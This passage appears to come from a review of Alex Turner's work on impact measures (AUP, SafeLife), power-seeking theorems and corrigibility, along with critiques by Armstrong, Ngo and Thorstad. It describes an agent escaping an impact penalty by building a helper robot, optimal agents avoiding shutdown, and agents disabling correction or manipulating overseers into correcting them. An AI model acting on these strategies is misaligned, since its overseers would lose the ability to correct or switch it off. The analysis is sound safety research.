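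The more surprising result was that the agent needed only five random goals. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before one happened to discourage wedging a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. Going hiking, for example, takes you further from the airport, whatever you wanted to do there. Turner told Filan that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for this, and he began the work that led to the power-seeking theorems partly to find one.

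### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states, and each had one possible side effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built from Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells. Depending on the task, it earns reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells earn it nothing, so an ordinary agent has no reason to spare them, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking past. The researchers measured side effects as the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have developed without the agent.

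Learning values for random reward functions over billions of states would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, on what the agent saw during its first 100,000 steps, when it moved at random. The autoencoder compressed each view of the board to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise that number. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the penalty on, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

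The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. On a simple board where nothing appeared at random and the task was to grow grey cells, AUP caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects and earned more reward. With more green cells on the board, AUP caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it earned about as much reward as PPO but cut side effects by only a quarter. On the hardest board, where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects.

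The researchers also trained a cruder agent, called Naive, that received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three static boards, though it earned less reward. On the board with random yellow cells, it usually earned nothing. Penalizing all change works well where little would have changed anyway. AUP had the advantage of letting an agent push a crate aside and put it back with little penalty, and it still worked when the board changed by itself.

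Turner emphasised to Filan that one auxiliary reward was enough, even though he might have expected a bigger world to need more. But the choice of reward mattered. The researchers also tried a random reward computed directly from a shrunken image of the board, without the autoencoder. On the board with random yellow cells, it matched AUP's reward and cut PPO's side effects by 48%, but on the red-cell task it did no better than PPO. AUP did worse with four or eight learned rewards than with one, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals, so any one goal could stand in for the others. That would explain why one reward was enough but not why eight were worse, which they left as an open question.

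They also wondered whether the penalty was steering the agent towards useful behaviour as well as away from damage, because AUP sometimes learned the task faster than PPO. If so, some of AUP's success might not carry over to tasks where caution and progress conflict.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers tested agents on the same boards they had trained on, usually in sets of eight. Results varied between sets of boards, and in a further set of runs on the easiest task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, not 28%. Still, when every episode took place on a new board, one version of AUP cut side effects substantially without losing reward. In the runs that varied the number of boards and the detail of the autoencoder, even the worst version of AUP had fewer side effects than PPO. Each AUP run took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared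 with 6 for PPO. The penalty shapes only the finished policy, so an agent could still do serious damage while it was learning.

Turner's LTFF grant was only one source of funding for this paper. He also reported income from a job at CHAI, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly supported Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli.

### The trouble with doing nothing

AUP compares every action with doing nothing, and Filan pressed Turner on a case from Krakovna's paper *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*. A robot opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Closing it saves the vase, which changes what the robot could achieve compared with doing nothing, so AUP penalizes the robot for closing the door but not for leaving it open.

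Turner wanted a baseline that moves with events because people respond to what an agent does. If they dislike what it has done and come to correct it, the penalty should take that response as given and discourage the agent from resisting correction. He admitted that the calculation treats a person coming to correct the agent the same as a gust of wind, and he did not know how to fix this without losing the benefit.

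In some environments an agent cannot do nothing, such as when it always moves forward through a branching path and closes off options at every fork. For small environments where the worst danger is breakage, Turner considered replacing the comparison with doing nothing by a comparison with a policy that keeps as many options open as possible. Filan suggested a policy that keeps the agent's options at their present level. Turner thought both would go wrong beside a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a bin. The agent has no task there and should leave the belt alone, but sushi on a belt gives it more options than sushi in a bin, so either comparison would favour stopping the belt.

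Filan also worried that AUP measures what the robot can no longer do, when a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner answered that a designer knows which actions a robot can take but would struggle to write down a person's. He argued that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. But he granted that a robot's abilities can differ from a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about agents that care for a weaker party, makes the same point when it discusses AUP as related work, remarking that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

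### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, found a way around the penalty. His February 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld containing the parts of a second robot. The agent earns its reward when either robot presses a blue button. Its one auxiliary reward is for a robot pressing a red button, so it is penalized whenever it changes how easily it could get the red button pressed.

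The agent assembles the second robot, programs it to stand still for two turns and then pursue the agent's goal, and switches it on. None of this incurs a penalty, because the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before. From then on the agent does nothing, which is never penalized when the comparison is with doing nothing, while the second robot can go anywhere and gather anything.

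Planning ahead closes only part of the gap. A plan has to assume what the agent will do over the next few steps, and the agent can program its helper to protect the agent's abilities while the agent follows that course and to do anything once the agent departs from it. The trick partly fails if the assumed course is doing nothing, because the agent is really doing nothing too and the helper cannot tell the difference.

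Armstrong then considered the comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted. Here the helper is still restricted, but less than the agent itself would be. He accepted that the restrictions pile up as the number of auxiliary rewards grows, but replied that a human had found ways around some of them and that a capable agent could probably find ways around more. The agent would only need to bring the penalty below what it would incur by doing the job itself. *Appendix*, a companion post, adds that a helper with enough power has many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards steady and so keep the penalty low.

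The only version that survived his analysis compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, and penalizes only losses of ability. But it does nothing to stop an agent from gaining power. In Turner's own tests, using full inaction as the baseline also made an agent put the rescued vase back on the belt.

More generally, Armstrong argues that because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can lower it by limiting its own later actions. Using a helper is one convenient way to do this. Turner's experiments don't show how serious the problem is, because the agent could not build a second robot in either the gridworlds or SafeLife.

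Turner was also considering penalizing very capable agents for becoming better able to achieve their own goal, instead of basing the penalty on their ability to achieve a range of other goals. On his website, TurnTrout, he put the chance that this would be better for superhuman agents at 65%. It would not obviously defeat Armstrong's construction, because the agent could program its helper to stay idle whenever the agent itself was pursuing the goal in earnest, which is the situation assumed in the penalty calculation.

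### How much caution can an agent afford?

With a high enough λ, an AUP agent does nothing useful. In the gridworlds this happened once λ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. In SafeLife the agent became more cautious when λ reached 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, so that early mistakes come from too much caution. This is practical if someone can test the agent at each setting and see the damage, but much less so if the first serious side effect is a disaster.

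Some tasks cannot be done with little impact. One commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* gave the examples of making money and winning a war. The commenter argued that an agent doing such tasks would need a detailed model of its user's values to choose among side effects, and would then not need a separate penalty. Turner replied that the designers may not know whether that model is right, so he saw an impact measure as extra protection, like an off-switch. This is a good answer for an agent that fetches parcels, but it does not explain how a penalty on large effects could help with a task whose purpose is a large effect.

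In SafeLife, AUP earned more reward than PPO on two tasks, about the same on one and less on another, so avoiding side effects did not always reduce performance. Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that it must. Turner and colleagues pointed out that this could still be true of optimal policies, since their own result was about learned ones. They also warned that where the penalty did reduce performance, developers might drop it to get ahead of competitors.

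By 2021 this had become one of Turner's main reasons for doubting the ambitious use of impact measures. He asked Filan to imagine an advanced system with a knob that sets how much impact it may have. Even if the knob worked perfectly, each company would be tempted to turn it a little further than its rivals, and one company turning it too far could cause a catastrophe. He also said that the approach does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it on. AUP changes the reward function, so it helps only if the trained system acts on that reward.

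He had always been much less confident about AUP for powerful agents. On TurnTrout he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents are less capable than people. He gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula prevents catastrophes, even setting inner alignment aside. These are guesses about his own idea, and he later came to think AUP pointless for advanced AI. The experiments are consistent with the 65% estimate but provide little evidence about the 25% estimate.

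### Who uses it now?

Few researchers seem to have built on AUP recently. The most substantial use is Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which adapts AUP's penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent. It reports fewer ethical violations in text-based games with little loss of reward. Overman and Bayati note that the original method requires computing the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set λ, and does not guarantee how often the agent will do harm. They replace the values with any score an overseer can give and adjust λ as mistakes happen.

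Other recent work mostly just cites it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which is about constructing goals that accept updates, lists the gridworld paper in its references. No one appears to have tried the original method on a current language model, where computing the best achievable value of many goals would be a serious obstacle.

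## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they leave out?

The power-seeking theorems grew partly out of Turner's attempt to explain why attainable utility preservation needed only five random auxiliary goals. One possible explanation is that some situations are good for almost any goal an agent might have and others are bad for nearly all of them, so a few goals can represent the rest. The theorems give conditions under which most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. Turner published them in two NeurIPS papers, in 2021 and 2022.

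### Power as an average over goals

Turner explains the idea with a small game. The agent can eat candy, eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend, and it stays in the state it chooses forever. The agent's goal is undecided, so each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent with one available state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent with two can choose the better one and expect 2/3, and an agent with three can expect 3/4. In general, the best of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). This is because *n* random points split the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of the same average length, and the highest point lies one gap short of the end.

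In advance, none of the three states is better than the others. The agent does better with three than with one only because it can choose after it knows the rewards. Turner and colleagues use this average to measure how much power a state gives an agent, and they write the measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ *V*ᴿ(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and *V*ᴿ(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for the reward function *R* earns from state *s*. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

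This definition fits a common philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Having money increases that ability, and being handcuffed reduces it. The definition also avoids some odd results of an older measure, empowerment, which in a simple deterministic world depends on how many states an agent can reach in *n* steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, empowerment keeps changing as *n* alternates between odd and even. In another, two states have the same empowerment although only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a late reward independently.

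An action seeks POWER only relative to another action, when it leads on average to states with more POWER. A thief who steals a fortune and then burns it seeks POWER by stealing the money and gives it up by burning it. The comparison can also depend on patience. If one roommate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year, the first has more POWER when γ is near 0 and the second when γ is near 1.

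### How often is it best to wait?

Now suppose the agent can either eat candy at once or wait, and only waiting lets it choose between chocolate and a hug on the next step. The candy state has a POWER of 1/2 and the waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, so waiting seeks POWER. Whether waiting is also optimal depends on the reward function. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the chance that a reward function drawn from the distribution has an optimal policy that takes the action.

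This game is small enough to work out by hand. Averaged over time, eating candy earns the candy reward, while waiting earns (1 − γ) times the reward for the waiting state plus γ times the better of chocolate and hug. The candy reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any given number is that number. The chance that waiting is better therefore equals the average payoff of waiting:

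(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that gives no weight to future reward waits half the time. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 it waits 65% of the time, and as γ approaches 1 the share approaches two thirds. This is because a very patient agent's return depends almost entirely on where it ends up, and two of the three places it can end up are reached through the waiting state.

The same holds for being switched off if shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. Turner takes an 11-state grid from an AI textbook and lets one of the states stand for shutdown. The agent can stay in any state it reaches. If the rewards are random and the agent is patient, ending up in the shutdown state is optimal only when that state has the highest reward, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening. Adding more states lowers the chance.

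### From random rewards to rearranged ones

The theorems in early versions of the paper, which first appeared in 2019, assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Real tasks don't fit this assumption. The workshop robot, for example, earns a reward only for reaching the parcel. If a designer only ever rewards candy, eating candy is always best, however many other states there are. Turner tried to extend the results in a post called *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, but he later removed its proof sketches because he thought the correct theorems would look different.

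The final version starts from any reward function at all, including one that the designer has already fixed, and considers every way of giving the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues call this set of rearrangements the orbit of the reward function. If a designer gives 10 to candy, 5 to chocolate and 0 to a hug, the orbit has six members, counting only these three states:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best action for a patient agent |
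|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Eat candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Eat candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |

The proof doesn't require the whole list. If candy is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes chocolate best, so waiting becomes the best choice. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions that favour candy never turn into the same one. Each reward function that favours candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting, which means at least as many reward functions favour waiting as favour candy. The argument works for any rewards because it doesn't depend on their size or how likely they are.

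For larger environments, Turner and colleagues look for a similar swap that turns everything the agent could do after one action into something it could do after the other. They show that at least as many members of the orbit favor the action with more options as favor the other action. The method also works for distributions over reward functions. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and the theorem again gives an ordinary statement about probability.

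"Most" here means only that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the larger set of options as strictly favour the smaller one. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough. Turner and colleagues also show that if the larger set contains a further option that is uniquely best for some reward function, then in at least one orbit more members strictly favour the larger set than strictly favour the smaller one.

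The early version estimated how probable an action was, given a stated belief about rewards. The final version covers far more cases, but for a reward function that the designer has already fixed, it counts rearrangements of that function instead of estimating a probability. The count doesn't depend on which rearrangements anyone would choose.

### When the theorems apply

In the 2021 paper's main example, an agent must choose between a left room, a right room and permanent shutdown, and cannot reverse the choice. Each room has two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The left room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in one of its states. If the left room's states are matched with the right room's, the agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left, and has one extra option.

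With uniformly random rewards, the inner states on the right have a POWER of 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2. The inner state on the left where the agent can stay has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for an impatient agent (γ near 0) and falls toward 7/12 for a patient one (γ near 1), because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step.

Going right is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor, provided that the right side contains a copy of everything available on the left and the agent can enter either room only by choosing it now. If the agent could still reach the right room after going left, it would give up nothing by going left.

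Exact copies of this kind are hard to find outside toy examples. Turner and colleagues need weaker conditions when γ equals 1, meaning the agent cares only about long-run average reward. They compare only the patterns an agent could settle into for good, such as staying in one state or going round a loop, and ignore how it gets there. The larger set of patterns is favored in most of the orbit if it contains a copy of the smaller one and neither set shares states with the other patterns that could be best.

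The result about shutdown follows from this. For any given state, if the agent could settle in at least two others, then under most reward functions it does better to settle somewhere else. A robot might still pass through that state, so the theorem doesn't mean that it will avoid a particular spot on the floor. But a robot cannot pass through shutdown, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. The same is true of dying in Pac-Man, where a player that avoids the ghost can reach thousands of other endings.

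Turner and colleagues also apply the theorems to a room with a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it reduces the agent's options. The workshop robot's optimal policy was to walk straight through its vase, because the designer had chosen a reward function that favored the shortest path and gave the vase no weight. The two claims are compatible, since the count can reveal little about one particular reward function.

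### More power is not always better

The theorems are not true by definition, even though POWER already measures how well an optimal agent does. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which the agent can go to either of two states. One keeps three final outcomes open and has a POWER of 3/4, and the other keeps only two of them open and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going to the state with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

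This happens because the first state is a detour. For two thirds of reward functions, the agent can also reach the best of the three outcomes through the second state. POWER is an average, so it reflects how much the agent gains in the remaining third of cases, while optimality probability measures only how often each action is best.

The theorems in the 2021 paper also cover only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and only policies that are exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to less ideal agents, but they did not prove it. They also wrote that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

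The model contains only one agent, so it can't represent one agent taking power from another. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. But they say they do not formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. They cite experiments on a related question, in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary and an agent that maximised it was helpful. Those experiments show that disempowering people is harmful, but provide no evidence that most reward functions lead to it.

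### Retargetability replaces optimality

The candy proof works because swapping the rewards also changes the decision. Optimal agents have this property, but so do some other agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore assumes the property itself instead of assuming that the agent is optimal.

The theorem applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. For a small set of outcomes *A* and a larger set *B*, the procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least *n* settings favour *B* for each one that favours *A*. The 2021 paper had left open whether a million suitable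 rearrangements would mean a stronger tendency than one, and this theorem shows that they do.

In their example, Pac-Man can either die to a nearby ghost or escape and end the game with an apple or a cherry. The next table counts the settings for several procedures. For most of them, the settings are the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, while the numerical rule has its own six settings.

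| Procedure | How it picks an ending | Settings that favour survival | Settings that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the highest reward | 4 | 2 |
| Minimiser | Takes the lowest reward | 4 | 2 |
| Satisficer | Picks at random among rewards of at least 3 | 2 (4 ties) | 0 |
| Random choice | Ignores the rewards | 6 | 0 |
| Numerical rule | Dies on setting 1, survives on 2 to 6 | 5 | 1 |
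| Stubborn rule | Always dies | 0 | 6 |

Every rule except the stubborn one is retargetable and satisfies the theorem, including one that ignores its rewards and one that always picks the worst ending. This makes the theorem much more general than the 2021 results, but it also shows how little "seeking power" requires. Pac-Man survives under most settings because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, whether or not anything in the procedure resembles a goal. Random choice here means picking an ending at random and then reaching it, which takes competence, as driving to a random address does.

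### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Learning algorithms have struggled with the game because rewards are rare.

On the first move of the game, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A procedure that chooses the move with the highest immediate reward favours one of the other four moves at least four times as often as it favours down. The same holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries out moves and then repeats the one that has given the best rewards. This has little to do with seeking power. If going down were the only way to stay alive, these procedures would mostly pick other moves and die, while an agent that cared about where it ended up would mostly go down. Whether retargetability leads to power-seeking depends on whether changing the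 agent's settings redirects it between actions or between final outcomes.

They then consider an agent that is rewarded only for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the player can then reach other rooms, items and scores. For a perfect planner, the ratio of settings that favour leaving to settings that favour staying is roughly the ratio of screens possible after leaving to screens possible after staying.

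Training is harder to analyse, because a learning algorithm can only pursue outcomes it has found. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the final reward adds a fixed value for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of values can make it leave. They compare it with an imagined algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm learned to stay in the first room with its key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make the player leave to get the sword.

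This example is weaker than it looks because the player can also get both the key and the sword. Every item has a positive value, so having both is always better than having the key alone. A fully optimal player would therefore leave the first room under every setting, and the swap matters only for a suboptimal algorithm.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from the comparison that better learning algorithms are more useful because developers can point them at many different tasks, which makes them more retargetable. They argue that the agents of 2022 were not dangerous in this way because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, even though resisting would often be optimal. If so, the danger would increase as training improved.

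They also list cases in which the results would not be worrying. An agent might share human interests, or its decisions might not be retargetable, or might be retargetable only between actions. For instance, a robot that makes maps could reasonably protect itself from accidental deactivation.

### Are optimal policies a useful model?

In an online exchange with Turner about the earlier results, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He said the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be "absurdly, impossibly complex" and would take infinite computing power to find. He compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which can be mistaken for skill in a very simple game.

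Turner answered that developers often use algorithms that eventually converge on the optimal policy. He admitted that the proofs he had in mind cover only algorithms that store a separate entry for every situation, and that nobody uses these for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the theory carries over to neural networks, and that developers prefer algorithms that work to algorithms with proofs.

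Turner also compared his model to the spherical cow in the physics joke. He said it is better to start with a simple model and work out which of its differences from reality matter than to have no model. Ngo agreed that some simple models are useful, but said that others leave people who study them with a worse understanding than before. He said Turner had not shown which kind his was.

Turner's best reply was that people can predict what a capable agent won't do even when they can't predict what it will do. He could not say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. If most goals go better when the agent stays on, and ordinary people can see this, then a smarter agent should be able to see it too, however far it is from optimal. The agent needs to find only one policy that beats shutdown, not the best one. Turner also gave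 an example of how reasoning from optimal policies to real agents can go wrong. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, the optimal policy for most goals would be to carry it out, but nobody should expect a real agent to find it.

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues partly address this point by defining POWER relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. In their example, two routes each have half of the available first moves. The first route leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but the agent can reach two of them only through one particular action each, out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more POWER on the second route, while an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the first. With uniform random rewards, POWER at the start would be 1/2 for an agent that acts at random,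 3/4 for one that knows the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 for one that knows all five.

This doesn't address another part of Ngo's objection, that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions its developers can write down. He imagined that neural networks might easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Such agents could do well on almost any reward function in training without ever treating survival or resources as useful. Turner agreed that this mattered, and said his theorems helped us understand superintelligent agents only if those agents pursued the rewards they had been trained on. Replacing optimality with retargetability in 2022 didn't resolve this objection, because the result still depends on how changing the reward function changes what the agent learns.

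Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that his own work was much less useful because he had not listened. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan with internal goals.

### What would it take to get from options to catastrophe?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems' mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. His argument builds on an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which also criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal treatment of resource acquisition.

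Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful for a wide range of goals, that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He gives three arguments that the theorems don't establish the third claim.

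Thorstad calls the first problem premise shifting. He reads Turner and colleagues as arguing that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being switched off, which assumes that agents will have such goals. Their shutdown theorems are broader than that and cover reward functions of every kind, including harmless ones. But his main point still holds. Even if most agents would avoid shutdown, it takes a further argument to show that they would take over the world to do so. An agent in a better position to achieve its goals might use that position to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that a bias towards keeping options open need not favour disempowering people, since fewer people can mean fewer options.

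The second problem is that a simple change in the environment might remove the danger. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available in both rooms, so the same theorem favours going there. Either this is a real solution, and developers can fix the problem by giving agents a Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour, which also undermines the argument that it would avoid the single shutdown state.

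This is a strong objection to the 2021 theorems because it shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Turner and Tadepalli partially answer it in their treatment of Montezuma's Revenge, where the settings are the values of a few items instead of a reward for each screen. If the states in Dreamland don't differ in anything the agent's goals depend on, making Dreamland bigger doesn't make it more appealing. But this answer requires someone to know which features of the world an agent's goals will depend on, and the theorem doesn't identify them.

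Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 and two in the right room at 1. Most rearrangements of these values would lead it away from shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had one of them. Thorstad compares this to choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If someone's values for the four outcomes were shuffled at random, they would prefer a crime in three shuffles out of four. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making the person any more likely to commit one.

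Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to occur in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they warned that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither side has evidence about how hard that is. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would not need nearly perfect training to conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that current systems understand human values, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an atrocity in a hypothetical question,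 but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do with the power to act, because an agent can know which answer people want without having a goal that matches it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more abstract framework than the theorems to defend what its author calls an important kernel of truth in instrumental convergence. It concedes that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they offer, so knowing that agents tend to seek power does not help predict what they will do. This knowledge is more useful when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. If this is right, a tendency that is hard to see in ordinary tasks could still matter in the situations that worry people most. Like the theorems, though, the paper leaves open how likely any particular training process is to produce an agent whose goals would lead it to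 take that chance.

### "Most reward functions" and the agents people train

Most members of an orbit are reward functions that nobody would write. One rearrangement of the workshop robot's reward function might reward standing in a particular corner with the vase broken and the parcel still across the room. The theorems give this function the same weight as the one the designer wrote. So a result that holds for most of an orbit doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will seek power. Estimating that probability would also require knowing how developers choose rewards and how training on those rewards shapes the agent.

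Power-seeking could be more or less common among realistic reward functions than in the orbit as a whole. Turner argued to Ngo that ordinary reward functions are simpler and more regular than random ones. They usually add up reward over time and often let an agent earn it repeatedly, which gives the agent a reason to stay on and protect its source of reward. Power-seeking might therefore be more common among them. But Turner agreed that the conclusion might fail for randomly chosen goals of a more general kind, which score the whole history of the world at once, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some such goal.

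He defended the practical value of the results with an analogy. If people had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings into a computer would usually make it explode, they wouldn't type even a thesis on it until they understood what caused the explosions. This is a good argument for caution, since it puts the burden of proof on people who claim that their reward function is safe. But it doesn't show that most of the reward functions people would actually choose are dangerous.

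Even a developer who knew which reward function to worry about would still need to know whether the trained agent pursues it. The theory in Turner's doctoral thesis predicts power-seeking only insofar as learned policies optimise the reward function they were trained on. Soon afterwards, he argued elsewhere that training need not produce such policies.

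## What did the independent analyses of corrigibility find?

If avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, as the power-seeking theorems imply, a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown has to find or build an exception. Nate Soares and three co-authors set out what that would take in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, which give a number to each possible course of events. One describes the agent's normal work, and the other makes shutting down the best thing to do. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not stop people from pressing it, not press it or get anyone else to, build only helpers and successors that also obey it, and otherwise do its normal work well. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) lists these as five conditions. Holtman notes that Soares and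 his co-authors proved that the designs they considered failed the condition on helpers and successors, and that they called the problem wide open.

### Turner's three states

Turner took up the question because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had claimed that it is extremely hard to find coherent planning behaviour that lets people switch an agent off without giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so. "Coherent" here refers to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), which shows that an agent whose choices between gambles obey four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

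Turner (2021), in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, tests the claim in a small environment. The agent plans over ten steps and earns a reward only for the state it ends in, which is A, B or C. On the first step it can disable the correction mechanism and then move freely among the three states. If it does anything else, people install a new policy that takes it to the state they have chosen. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to that new policy if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the correction mechanism intact, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

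If people have chosen A and the reward depends only on whether the agent reaches A, B or C, an agent that disables correction can reach the best of the three states. Accepting correction is therefore never better than disabling it, and is equally good only if A has the highest reward. If the three rewards differ, A has the highest in a third of the ways of assigning them. But people want to be able to decide later which of the three states to send the agent to. An agent that is weakly corrigible to all three policies must value A, B and C equally, so it has no goal.

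The reward could also depend on whether anyone corrected the agent. If every state is worth 1 after correction and 0 without it, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But if people would normally leave the agent alone and it could trick them into correcting it, it would do so, because correction is worth more. Any fixed ranking of final states runs into one of these two problems.

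The result depends on the agent caring only about the final outcome. A commenter objected that the proof fails if the reward function can score the whole course of events, including the agent's actions, as reward functions in an MDP usually can. Turner had considered one version of this, a penalty for disabling correction, and called it a hacky prohibition. The commenter replied that Turner had shown that such prohibitions might be necessary. Corrigibility is a preference about how an agent reaches an outcome, so we shouldn't expect a ranking of final outcomes to express it. The objection seems right, and it makes Turner's result narrower than Yudkowsky's claim. But a designer who penalises disabling correction has to specify what counts as disabling it, which is much like having to list every vase the agent shouldn't break.

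Another commenter described an agent in a hallway that should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If someone flips the switch and then flips it back, the agent passes the same spot several times. If each state has a fixed utility, those moves cannot all increase the agent's utility, just as someone who only walks downhill cannot return to where they started.

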